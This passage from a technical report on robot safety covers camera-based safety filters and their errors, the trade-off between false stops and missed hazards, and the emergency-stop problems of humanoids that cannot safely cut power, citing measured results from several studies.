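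These figures apply to delicate rules. A filter that must detect a 5-millimetre push needs millimetre accuracy, whereas one that keeps an arm half a metre from a person can absorb an error of a few millimetres in its margin. Rare, large errors matter more for people's safety. Bolla tested a neural network that located untouched objects to within 0.56 millimetres in half of all cases, but was off by 3.4 millimetres or more in the worst tenth. The filter's gain was 6.5 points smaller with this network than with artificial errors that had almost the same median but fewer extremes. A second tracker often lost objects that the robot had moved. On one set of tasks, a tenth of its errors for these objects were larger than 46 centimetres, which would use up most safety margins around a person. The typical error on a data sheet is therefore a poor guide to whether a camera is good enough for a filter.

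### Recognising danger and choosing a way out

An exact copy of the real world isn't available, so Bolla also trained neural networks to judge the proposals. The test measured how often a network rated an unsafe case as riskier than a safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across many situations, the networks that saw the proposed movement scored between 0.778 and 0.864. When ranking several proposals for the same situation, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560.

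Another network was given the situation but not the proposed movement, and it still scored 0.864 across situations. This explains the difference, because it suggests the networks had mostly learned to recognise dangerous situations and very little about which movements would make them worse. That might be enough to trigger a stop, which requires only a warning, but it isn't enough for a filter that has to choose a safer movement. Such a filter could have a good overall score on its data sheet and still choose a harmful movement.

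The networks had few useful examples to learn from. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations included both safe and unsafe proposals, and a larger collection of such cases might give better results.

A simpler design avoided most of the problem. When the exact simulator predicted a violation, the filter skipped the other proposals and compared the original movement with only the two lifting manoeuvres. For the one policy on which Bolla tried this, safety came within 0.8 points of the full filter on one set of tasks and 3.5 on the other. A good backup controller can therefore matter more than choosing well among the policy's proposals. Neither version was fast enough for a real robot, because finding a replacement for an unsafe movement took 5 to 8 seconds on the test computer and the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second.

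### Obstacles that move

Processing speed also limits other camera-based filters. Some use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image, to identify the obstacles in a scene. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Model Already Knows* that these models are too slow to run in every control cycle, so the filters usually run them once at the start. If someone then moves a cup into the arm's path, the filter still keeps the arm away from where the cup used to be.

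Park and colleagues measured the effect in simulations where an obstacle moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. They compared an unfiltered policy with a filter that kept the obstacle's starting position and one that updated all positions 20 times a second. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the collision rates were as follows:

| Filter | Collision rate with moving obstacles |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
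| Obstacle position set once at the start | 71% |
| Positions updated in every cycle | 27% |

When something moved, the filter with the old position was almost useless, even though the simulator had given it an exact starting position. On scenes where nothing moved, it did slightly better than the updating filter, which relied on camera images throughout. Tests with stationary objects can therefore favour a design that fails when something moves.

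The updating filter still let the robot hit something in more than a quarter of the episodes. Errors in the camera's depth readings made some obstacles appear too small, and the tracker sometimes confused one object with another. The filter also protected only the gripper, so the elbow could hit things undetected. On a workstation with two powerful graphics processors, the filter took 49 of the 50 milliseconds available in each cycle, leaving almost no time for a more detailed model.

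The filter saves time by taking information from the policy it supervises. It measures which object the policy's neural network attends to most, then treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. This works well when the policy is pursuing the right object. If the policy is pursuing the wrong one, the filter may stop protecting the object that needs it. Park and colleagues reduce this risk by treating everything as an obstacle when the attention signal is unclear, but this check would miss cases where the policy attends strongly to the wrong object.

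### Rules about meaning

Supporters of filters can reply that cameras allow rules based on what an object is, as well as how far away it is. A laser scanner measures distance but can't distinguish a hot pan from a cold one or a child from a low cupboard. A filter with a camera could keep a hot pan away from people, or slow the robot further when a child comes in. Such rules would be valuable in homes, where the contact limits measured on adults are least reliable.

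Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested a filter that takes its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". A neural network uses the camera images and the sentence to estimate whether a command could lead the robot to break the rule. If so, the filter looks for a similar command that it rates as safe. To separate errors in perception from errors in the filter, they also trained versions that received the true positions of all objects from the simulator. The table gives the share of 50 scenes in which the robot hit an object it had to avoid.

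| Task and type of filter | No filter | True positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, one filter for all rules | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block, separate filter for each rule | 76% | 48% | 56% |
| Wiping a table, one filter for all rules | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table, separate filter for each rule | 84% | 18% | 58% |

Using cameras instead of true positions made no difference in the first row but worsened performance by 40 percentage points in the last, mainly because the images lacked depth information. When the arm and an obstacle overlapped in the image, the filter couldn't determine whether they were touching or one was behind the other. Even with true positions, most versions let the robot collide in nearly half of the scenes, so better cameras alone wouldn't make these filters safe.

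The filters responded to the meaning of the sentence. In one experiment, the robot moved towards each of two objects in turn, and the rule forbade only one of them. During the block task, it touched the permitted object in 74% of trials and the forbidden one in 26%. A distance sensor would have treated both objects alike. With objects that the filter hadn't encountered in training, the rates were 60% and 52%, so most of the difference disappeared. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter transfers partially to new objects, which is fair for the block-stacking task but overstates the result for this one.

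A large pretrained model might recognise more situations. The researchers showed eleven vision-language models 500 images and asked whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the violations and correctly cleared 95% of the safe images. Another detected 86% but raised an alarm for 64% of the safe images. Two detected no violations. Newer models may do better, but missing 44% of violations falls far short of the reliability engineers expect of a light curtain.

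These results weaken the reply but don't refute it. They don't suggest that a distance sensor could enforce the rule about the milk box, and even an unreliable filter reduced collisions. The harm from a recognition error depends on what the rule changes. Suppose a robot slows down further whenever its camera detects a child. If the camera misses the child, the ordinary limits still apply, so the child is no worse off than without the rule. A rule that lets the robot move faster when the camera identifies a cardboard box is more dangerous, because a person mistaken for a box loses protection that a plain scanner would have given them.

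Some safety rules don't require the robot to recognize people or objects. Where children are likely to be present, a designer can apply a stricter contact limit to everyone and accept a slower robot. A robot that has taken a pan off a lit stove can treat the pan as hot based on the task it just did.

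## False stops and unnecessary overrides

Misclassifying a shadow in a camera image as a child can cause a false stop or, if the camera feeds a safety filter, an unnecessary override. The opposite error is a missed hazard, when the safeguard does not act even though someone is in danger. Any safeguard that relies on imperfect measurements makes both errors, and reducing one usually increases the other.

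### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose a robot must stop when a person comes within 1 metre, and its sensor measures distance with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 centimetres. If the threshold is exactly 1 metre, half of the readings for a person at that distance come out too long and the robot keeps moving. A higher threshold prevents this, but a person 1.2 metres away, who is in no danger, will then sometimes trigger a stop. For a single reading with normally distributed errors, the probabilities are:

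| Stop if the measured distance is below | Missed hazard (person at 1.0 m) | False stop (person at 1.2 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 50% | 0.003% |
| 1.10 m | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.15 m | 0.13% | 16% |
| 1.20 m | 0.003% | 50% |

Changing the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. A sensor with half the measurement error would reduce both rates to 0.003% at a threshold of 1.10 metres.

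The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of lift doors, which should almost never close on a person. False alarms matter less there, because people can nearly always take the stairs. The choice is harder for a walking robot, which may fall if it stops at the wrong moment.

A laser scanner's threshold can also be the number of consecutive detections it requires before it stops the machine. Raising that number calls for a larger protective field. If the scanner monitors a vertical plane, such as a doorway, a higher number could also let someone walk through unnoticed, as Kidman (2019) warns in *6 common mistakes when setting up safety laser scanners*. Someone 25 centimetres deep from chest to back, walking at 1.6 metres per second, blocks the plane for about 0.16 seconds. A scanner whose mirror takes 40 milliseconds per turn would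 detect them about four times, so it could miss them if it required six detections.

### Why most stops can be false

A safeguard that checks for people ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 100,000 wrongly detects a person and the errors are independent, the robot makes about three false stops a shift. A fleet of 100 such robots would make about 290. If a worker needed three minutes to reach and reset the robot after each stop, the resets would take more than 14 hours of staff time per shift.

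Automatic restarts considerably reduce the time lost to these stops. According to *Operational Safety*, a chapter from the manual of an Omron mobile robot, the robot waits at least two seconds after something enters its laser field, then looks for a way around the obstacle. If it finds none, it abandons the job and waits for the fleet software to assign another. At two seconds each, 290 stops take about ten minutes, plus the time to brake and speed up again.

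Real errors tend to come in bursts. A cloud of dust that hangs in front of a scanner for five seconds may cause 50 wrong readings but only one stop. Bursts also make repeated checks less useful. If errors were independent, stopping the robot only after two readings in a row that call for a stop would reduce the three false stops per shift to one in about 35,000 shifts. This check does little against the dust, because the dust is still there at the next reading.

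Because real danger is rare, false stops can greatly outnumber necessary ones. If somebody is in danger once every 20 shifts, the robot in this example makes about 58 false stops for every necessary one, even though each check of an empty field is right 99.999% of the time.

*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* describes a similar problem with alarms. A robot patrolled a care centre in Spain to look for patients who had fallen. It made 7,656 room inspections and raised 14 fall alarms, all of them false. That is only one false alarm per 547 inspections, but three patients fell during the trial, and each time the robot was idle or in another room. The staff had asked for a detector that reported every possible fall, even if this meant more false alarms. But when staff tested the robot by lying on the floor, it did not detect them, and one participant said they no longer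 had confidence in it.

### Voting between sensors

If a robot has more than one sensor, its designer has to decide what it does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, and the errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed hazards | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can stop the robot | 0.01% | 1.99% |
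| Both of two must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Suppose a robot has two independent sensors, each of which misses 1% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. If either sensor can stop the robot, the probability of missing a hazard is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and the probability of a false stop is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If both sensors must detect a hazard before the robot stops, the two probabilities are swapped. In an emergency stop circuit with two channels, either channel can stop the robot.

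Voting among three sensors reduces both errors, but it costs more and depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If one error in ten had a cause that affected every sensor at once, such as a rack hiding a person from all of them, the two-of-three rule would fail in about 0.12% of cases instead of 0.03%. Missed hazards under the "either can stop" rule would rise from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Combining different types of sensors removes some other shared causes. For example, ultrasonic sensors can detect glass and shiny surfaces, which optical sensors have trouble detecting.

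### What sets off a false stop

Things other than people cause many false stops. Besides dust, weld sparks and reflections, Kidman, a safety engineer at SICK, lists insects, steam, wood chips and dandelions, along with heavy rain, snow and fog outdoors. *Obstacle sensing*, a page from the German sensor maker ifm, adds patches of floor that software mistakes for objects.

A scanner that stops the machine in thick steam is still safe, but the machine may hardly run. Kidman advises buyers to consider this before choosing a scanner, because the problem can be expensive or impossible to fix later. He also warns against choosing a scanner for its range alone. Longer range requires greater sensitivity, which can make detection less robust, so a shorter-range model may cause fewer false trips.

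Other false stops involve a real person who is not in danger, such as a colleague walking past the cell. A more accurate sensor would not prevent these stops, because the sensor has detected the person correctly. A safeguard that tracks the danger more closely might prevent them. In tests, SARA shield let the arm complete far more of its movement than a fixed zone did.

### How often robots stop in practice

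There appear to be no public figures on how often industrial fleets of mobile robots stop for safety reasons, how many of those stops are false or how much working time they take up. ifm, which sells a product meant to prevent unnecessary stops, says that such stops lead to manual resets and erode operators' trust, but it gives no rates.

The closest public record comes from a laboratory at KTH, a university in Stockholm. *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics* (Klein and Jeong, 2026) includes a log of one robot that carried boxes there for nine eight-hour shifts. People could cross its path, and the log includes a reason whenever the robot reported that it was stuck. Klein and Jeong do not calculate a stop rate, and they caution that the data do not represent industrial robots in general. The published log also does not record whether a person in the way was in danger,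 so it cannot be used to separate false stops from necessary ones.

In the care-centre study, the robot called for help 225 times in 327.8 hours of operation because it could not recover from a navigation problem, or about once every hour and a half. Staff restarted the whole system 36 times and pressed the emergency button 45 times. Very few of those presses were for emergencies. The button released the motors, so staff used it when they had to push a stuck robot back to its charger. The number of emergency stops is therefore a poor measure of how often a robot puts people in danger.

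Other robot trials give figures for operator interventions and system faults, which are not rates of false stops. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that most interventions by a safety operator lasted less than 20 seconds and that the robot ran autonomously for more than 90% of mission time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 system faults on 22 of its 96 robots.

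A stop loses the most work when it halts an entire fleet. In *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) simulated 15 transport robots on a grid where a small area suddenly became unsafe. When every robot stopped, the fleet finished about 50 jobs. When robots stopped only if their routes took them into the area, it finished about 210. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of stopping fewer robots because the halted fleet never restarted. Each robot normally completed 14 or 15 jobs per 1,000-step run, so a 100-step halt would have reduced the fleet's total by only about 22 jobs.

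The researchers also tested a method that steers robots around the unsafe area. They proved that it causes no collisions if the robots always keep a minimum distance apart. For an area of three by three cells, that distance was 33 cells, which left room for only two or three working robots. The fleet finished 38 jobs, fewer than the fleet that stopped permanently, because the spacing limited it from the start of the run. With a spacing of 8 cells, the fleet finished about 125 jobs, but the proof no longer applied. In a more crowded test with 25 robots and an equally relaxed rule, Ogorelysheva and colleagues recorded collisions in 3% of runs.

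### Why people defeat safeguards

Lost time gives people a reason to bypass a safeguard. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports on a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines in the companies they knew. On 17.2% this was temporary, for particular tasks, and on 10% it was permanent. The answers differed widely between types of safeguard:

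| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said people defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats | 14.9% |

DGUV says the figure for protective devices is low because people generally find them less of a hindrance. This suggests that false stops are not the main reason for defeating safeguards, since protective devices such as light barriers, unlike fences, can stop a machine by mistake. The survey had no direct question about false stops.

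When asked about tasks, respondents most often named fault-finding and clearance (63.3%), followed by setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Workers often need to watch the machine move at close range during these jobs. If the manufacturer has not provided a safe operating mode for this, the safeguard prevents them from doing the work.

Just over half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. Where superiors tolerated the practice, the estimated share of machines with defeated safeguards was 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and respondents were about twice as likely to report a resulting accident (36.8% against 17.9%).

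All these figures are estimates from people DGUV recruited through trade fairs, journals and social media. The figures cover machinery in general, and robots may differ. When asked how to prevent the problem, 72.4% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machines. These safeguards could remove some of the motive, but the tests of camera-based filters described earlier suggest such systems still make too many errors to replace a light curtain.

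### Filters that leave a robot safe but stuck

An unnecessary override is harder to detect than a false stop, because the filter changes the command before anyone can see whether the original would have done harm. Hobbs and colleagues suggest indirect measures, such as how long the backup controller runs, how much the filter changes the commands, and whether it acts only near the edge of the safe set. These measures can fairly compare filters only if they supervise the same nominal controller, since a controller that issues more unsafe commands needs more correction.

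A series of overrides can end in deadlock, where the robot stays safe but makes no progress. Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 metres per second towards a goal directly behind a round pillar, and can change its speed instantly. A barrier filter lets the distance *d* to the pillar shrink by at most 2*d* per second. The nominal command passes until 2*d* = 0.5, or *d* = 0.25 metres. From there, the filter sends the closest permitted command, which keeps the robot's direction and lowers its speed to 2*d*. Any sideways movement would only take the command further from the nominal one. With *t* as the time in seconds since the filter first intervened, the distance is:

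*d* = 0.25 × e^(−2*t*)

After one second, the robot is 3.4 centimetres from the pillar and moving at 7 centimetres per second. It never hits the pillar or gets past it.

A robot that approached slightly off-centre would slide around the pillar. A long wall is worse, because the robot slides along it until it is directly opposite the goal and then stays there. The filter has worked as designed in both cases, since its rule does not require the robot to reach the goal. The nominal controller, or a planner above it, has to detect the lack of progress and choose another route.

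A robot can get stuck in a crowd even when there are no fixed obstacles. Derajić describes planning for the worst possible human movements as a known cause of the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner finds no permissible way forward. A person who may walk at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of 8 square metres after one second, or 32 after two. If people are scattered at random with an average of one per 10 square metres, these circles cover about 55% of the floor after one second and 96% after two, which leaves almost no free floor for a robot that needs two seconds to move and stop again.

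Predicting where people are likely to walk leaves more free space, but the robot's safety then depends on the prediction. The robot can keep a margin based on the prediction's uncertainty, but *CoCoNav* (2026) points out that even a well-calibrated margin does not specify what the robot should do when the margin leaves its planner too little room.

*Don't Risk It!* (Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate how close each possible path would bring a robot to an obstacle or a person, and how uncertain that estimate is. Among 45 pedestrians, the robot succeeded in 85% of runs, compared with about 78% for the earlier predictive planner, and it froze less often. The new planner adds risk and progress into one score, so enough progress can outweigh a risk. The weight on risk is another threshold, and raising it makes collisions less likely but freezing more likely.

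### When an override takes a policy beyond its training data

Overrides can also make a learned policy worse at its task. The demonstrations used to train it cover only some of the robot's possible positions. If a filter pushes the arm to a position they don't cover, the camera images and joint angles no longer resemble the training data, and the policy's next commands may be useless.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real arm with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or push a drawer shut, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every test run. The study compared three training sets of equal size. Ordinary demonstrations took the direct path and varied demonstrations took curved or sideways paths, both with no obstacle in the way. Avoidance demonstrations went over or around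 an obstacle. A run counted as a safe success if the robot finished the task without a collision. The ranges in the table cover the two tasks.

| Training data | Filter | Runs without collision | Safe success, π0.5 | Safe success, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 100% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied | Yes | 100% | 65–75% | 70–75% |
| Avoidance | Yes | 100% | 75–90% | 75–90% |

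When π0.5 was trained on ordinary data, the filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 almost never finished its task. Without the filter, it finished 30% of the sponge runs and 45% of the drawer runs, hitting the obstacle each time. Training on the varied demonstrations solved most of this problem, even though they contained no blocked paths. This supports the explanation that unfamiliar positions caused the failures.

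π0.5 still needed the filter after training on better data. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the model avoided collisions in 80% of the sponge runs after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%.

Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, so a measured success rate of 65% could reflect a true rate from about 41% to 85%. The improvement from 5% to 65% is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

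The obstacle made these overrides necessary, but an unnecessary override could push a policy into the same unfamiliar positions without preventing any harm. A filter with overly wide margins may therefore cause failed tasks as well as delays. A filter can avoid pushing the policy into unfamiliar positions by braking along its intended path, as SARA shield does. However, Huang and colleagues note that braking alone cannot get the robot past an obstacle that blocks the path.

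### An override designed to act late

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which rescued the unconscious student pilot in 2016, intervenes as late as it safely can. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when no collision was near, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

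To decide how late an automatic recovery should start, engineers used the time available, which is how long the aircraft can wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

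The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety margins for low flying or switch the system off. These exceptions reduce unnecessary overrides but leave the aircraft unprotected from some hazards.

The F-16's system can wait this long because the ground does not move, the aircraft carries a terrain map, and the recovery manoeuvre is always the same. A robot among people has to allow for movements it cannot predict, so it must act earlier. The F-16's engineers could also measure when an alert pilot would react. A learned policy may never react to a hazard that was missing from its training data, so there is less reason to make a filter wait for the policy to respond.

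## Robots that cannot safely cut power

A robot that balances on two legs, like an aircraft in flight, needs a working control system to stay out of danger. Cutting the power to a factory arm removes a hazard, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, which is itself a hazard.

ISO is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The standard had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026. The draft applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

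### Why the safe state needs a working controller

A humanoid carries its weight high above a small base. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give the average height of current models as 163 centimetres and the average weight as 66 kilograms. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the robot can release about this much energy in a fall:

66 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 580 J

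Only part of that energy would reach a person in the way, but SARA shield's limit for a blunt blow to the face is 0.11 joules.

Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may be unbalanced in the pose in which it locks. A simple pendulum model shows how quickly it would topple. If the centre of mass starts a distance *x*₀ beyond the edge of the feet, that distance grows with time *t* as:

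*x* = *x*₀ × cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(*h*/*g*)

Here *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, *τ* is 0.30 seconds. If a locked robot starts at rest with its centre of mass 2 centimetres beyond the edge, its centre of mass is 27 centimetres beyond the edge one second later.

The safe state of a humanoid is therefore usually a balanced stand, which it can hold only while its battery, sensors and balancing policy keep working. If the balancing policy caused the emergency, the robot still has to rely on it to stop. Machinery standards are based on the assumption that a machine is safe once its power is off, a mismatch that Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap".

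Four legs make a shutdown safer on a flat floor, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that an abrupt shutdown on stairs or a narrow ledge can make a four-legged robot fall. It cites an experiment in which the impact speed was about three times as high in uncontrolled falls as in a controlled descent, which means about nine times the energy.

### Gait phase and braking

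How quickly a humanoid can stop depends on its gait phase, the point it has reached in its step. With both feet on the ground, it has a large area of support and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The same pendulum model gives the point where the robot has to place its foot to come to rest, known as the capture point:

distance ahead of the centre of mass = *v* × √(*h*/*g*)

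At a walking speed *v* of 0.5 metres per second, this distance is 15 centimetres. If the foot on the ground reaches only 10 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, the robot can't stop on that foot if it is walking faster than 0.33 metres per second. It has to finish the step first, even in an emergency. Ding and colleagues therefore set the separation distance using the longest stopping time, which occurs when the robot is on one foot.

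Braking too hard can also cause a fall. If the body stays rigid, the greatest deceleration that won't tip the robot over its toes is:

*a* = *g* × (distance from centre of mass to toes) / *h* = 9.81 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1 m/s²

That is a third of the braking assumed for the robot in the separation example. A humanoid can brake a little harder by swinging its arms or bending at the waist, but the limit remains. Harder braking generally makes a factory arm's stop shorter and safer, but for a humanoid this is true only until the braking upsets its balance.

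Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot to walking speeds from which it can recover. They also recommend treating a fault in the balancing policy as a fall hazard that calls for physical protection. A barrier that keeps people out of reach of a falling robot doesn't depend on the robot's software.

### Choosing a posture before power is lost

Prather and Keller propose a scale for how robots respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

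| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to all components immediately |
| 1 | Use brakes to absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | Curl up to reduce the area the robot could hit, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Observe the surroundings, then plan a quick move to a safe state |
| 4 | Always operate so that a failure or loss of power won't endanger anyone nearby |

A variant of level 3 keeps enough power in the joints to complete the move after the main supply fails. At level 4, the robot has already prepared for the failure, so it doesn't need to react. For example, it might always hold a pose from which it would collapse away from people. This would be difficult for a robot helping someone out of bed, since it has to lean over the person.

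Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company first relied on a remote emergency stop for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, and later added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with that controller failed, Digit fell. The tracked rescue robot described earlier can safely cut its motors when it loses its radio signal, but a humanoid that does the same falls over.

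Agility Robotics then put a safety controller on Digit and added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled stop before cutting power. This type of stop suits a humanoid only if the robot ends in a posture that is stable without power. The Digits the company had deployed by then still worked behind physical barriers.

The fifth version, announced in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it detects people and then avoids them, stops or sits down. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 metres would cut the energy of a later fall by more than half, and kneeling also gives the robot a wider base. But the robot has to detect the person early enough to get down, and its joints have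 to keep working until it is down.

Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that a Chinese standard for humanoid robots says they must enter a minimal risk condition, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering their arms, when they lose their connection or face an unfamiliar situation. Either response may suit a robot already standing on both feet, but a robot that freezes mid-step could fall.

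### A certified signal and an uncertified stop

Ding and colleagues built a work cell to find out how far existing standards can cover a humanoid's protective stop. In it, a G1 humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree carries small cubes between two stations in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor encloses most of the workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side.

If someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command to the robot over a radio link. Software on the robot then commands the walking policy to stand still. The curtain and the safety controller are certified, but the robot's response is not. The receiving software runs on the same ordinary onboard computer as the balancing policy, so a fault in that computer could affect both the stop command and the robot's balance.

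The Siemens reference chain has a total probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) because it ends in two monitored contactors. The humanoid cell uses a walking policy instead of contactors, and nobody has established a PFH for that policy.

The stopping time also depends mainly on the uncertified part:

| Step | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
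| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio link carries the command | 30–39 ms | Measurement |
| Robot's software receives it | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot reaches a balanced stand | 0.3–1.0 s | Measurement |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot accounts for more than nine-tenths. At the standard walking speed, a person covers this distance in that time:

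1,600 mm/s × 1.1 s = 1,760 mm

A light curtain with a resolution of 30 millimetres adds 128 millimetres for reach, which brings the separation to about 1.89 metres. The fixed machine in the earlier example, which stopped in 0.3 seconds, needed only 0.61 metres.

If the humanoid were also walking towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second for the whole 1.1 seconds, the separation would have to grow by another 0.55 metres, to 2.44 metres. A workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres leaves little or no room for that, so the curtain would have to stand well outside the workspace, or the robot would have to stay away from the open side. Ding and colleagues limit the robot's speed and the points it may walk to.

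The delay can be longer than 1.1 seconds, because the safety system lets the radio link stay silent for up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the signal as lost. With this limit in place of the measured 39 milliseconds, the total delay is 1.27 seconds, in which a person walks just over 2 metres.

The researchers also tested what happened when the robot lost communication while moving. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its wired connection and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced stand, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Adding the 192-millisecond limit to the longest stopping time in the table gives 1.19 seconds, and the slowest stop took slightly longer than that. This is another reason not to treat 1.1 seconds as a firm upper limit.

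Twelve successes are encouraging but can't establish a low failure rate. If the robot fell in one stop out of five, there would still be about a 7% chance of no falls in 12 independent trials. The paper reports no success rates for stops triggered by the light curtain or the emergency button. It leaves those results, and the full relationship between walking speed and stopping distance, to a later study.

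Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the robot's response to a category 1 stop, but note that they haven't verified whether or when power is removed. If the robot stays powered so that it can stand, the response is closer to category 2.

### PRISM: predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid would be safer if it could tell when a stop was likely to fail. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, train a neural network to make this prediction, using a method called PRISM. For each state *x*, the network estimates:

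*V*(*x*) = the probability that the fallback controller, started in state *x*, brings the robot to a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation on the way

A state counts as stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold, *α*. These states resemble the safe set of a filter with one fixed backup controller, but membership in the set depends on an estimated probability instead of a guarantee. Unlike model predictive shielding, PRISM runs its simulations in advance and trains the network to predict their outcomes.

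The test robot was again a Unitree G1. It took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. The fallback controller brought the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default position, using no information about the surroundings. The training works as follows:

1. Record the robot's states while it performs the task.
2. Load selected states into a simulator and trigger the fallback controller from each one.
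3. Label a state safe if the simulated robot reaches the stable stance, and unsafe if it falls or hits something.
4. Train the network on these labels and find the kinds of states where its predictions are worst.
5. Record more runs, take more samples from those difficult states, and train again.

Sampling the difficult states more densely reduced the number of simulated stops needed for training. In simulation, PRISM detected 87.9% of unsafe states after training on 7,339 examples. A network trained on evenly spaced samples detected 78.3% with about the same number of examples, and needed 12,564 examples to reach 89.2%.

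Sun and colleagues then tested the method on five new runs recorded on the real robot:

| Training method | Training examples | Unsafe states classified correctly | Safe states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Even sampling, 20 runs | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Even sampling, 33 runs | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

On recordings from the real robot, PRISM missed the fewest unsafe states but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. Its average accuracy across safe and unsafe states was 82%, against about 85% for each of the other two networks. PRISM may therefore have caught more unsafe states because it flags states more readily, not because it is better at telling safe from unsafe. The labels came from replaying the recordings in the simulator, so these figures measure agreement with simulated stops, not physical ones.

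In this task, unsafe states typically occurred when the robot's legs were still and its arms hit something during the stop, mainly while it was picking up or placing the object. The results therefore give more evidence about stopping a robot with its hands near a conveyor than about stopping one in mid-step.

They also raise a difficulty with using the monitor to trigger a stop. If the network correctly predicts that a stop will fail, stopping at that moment is likely to cause the collision it predicts. The robot might do better to withdraw its arm first. A useful monitor has to warn while a stop can still succeed, or hand over to another controller that returns the robot to a state where it can stop safely. Sun and colleagues suggest such a recovery controller but leave connecting the monitor to the robot's switching logic for future work.

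### The threshold and the effect of friction

Changing the threshold trades missed hazards for false alarms, as it does with a distance sensor. Sun and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, using equal numbers of safe and unsafe states:

| Threshold | Unsafe states classified correctly | Safe states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.49 | 98.44% | 78.56% |
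| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 96.82% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

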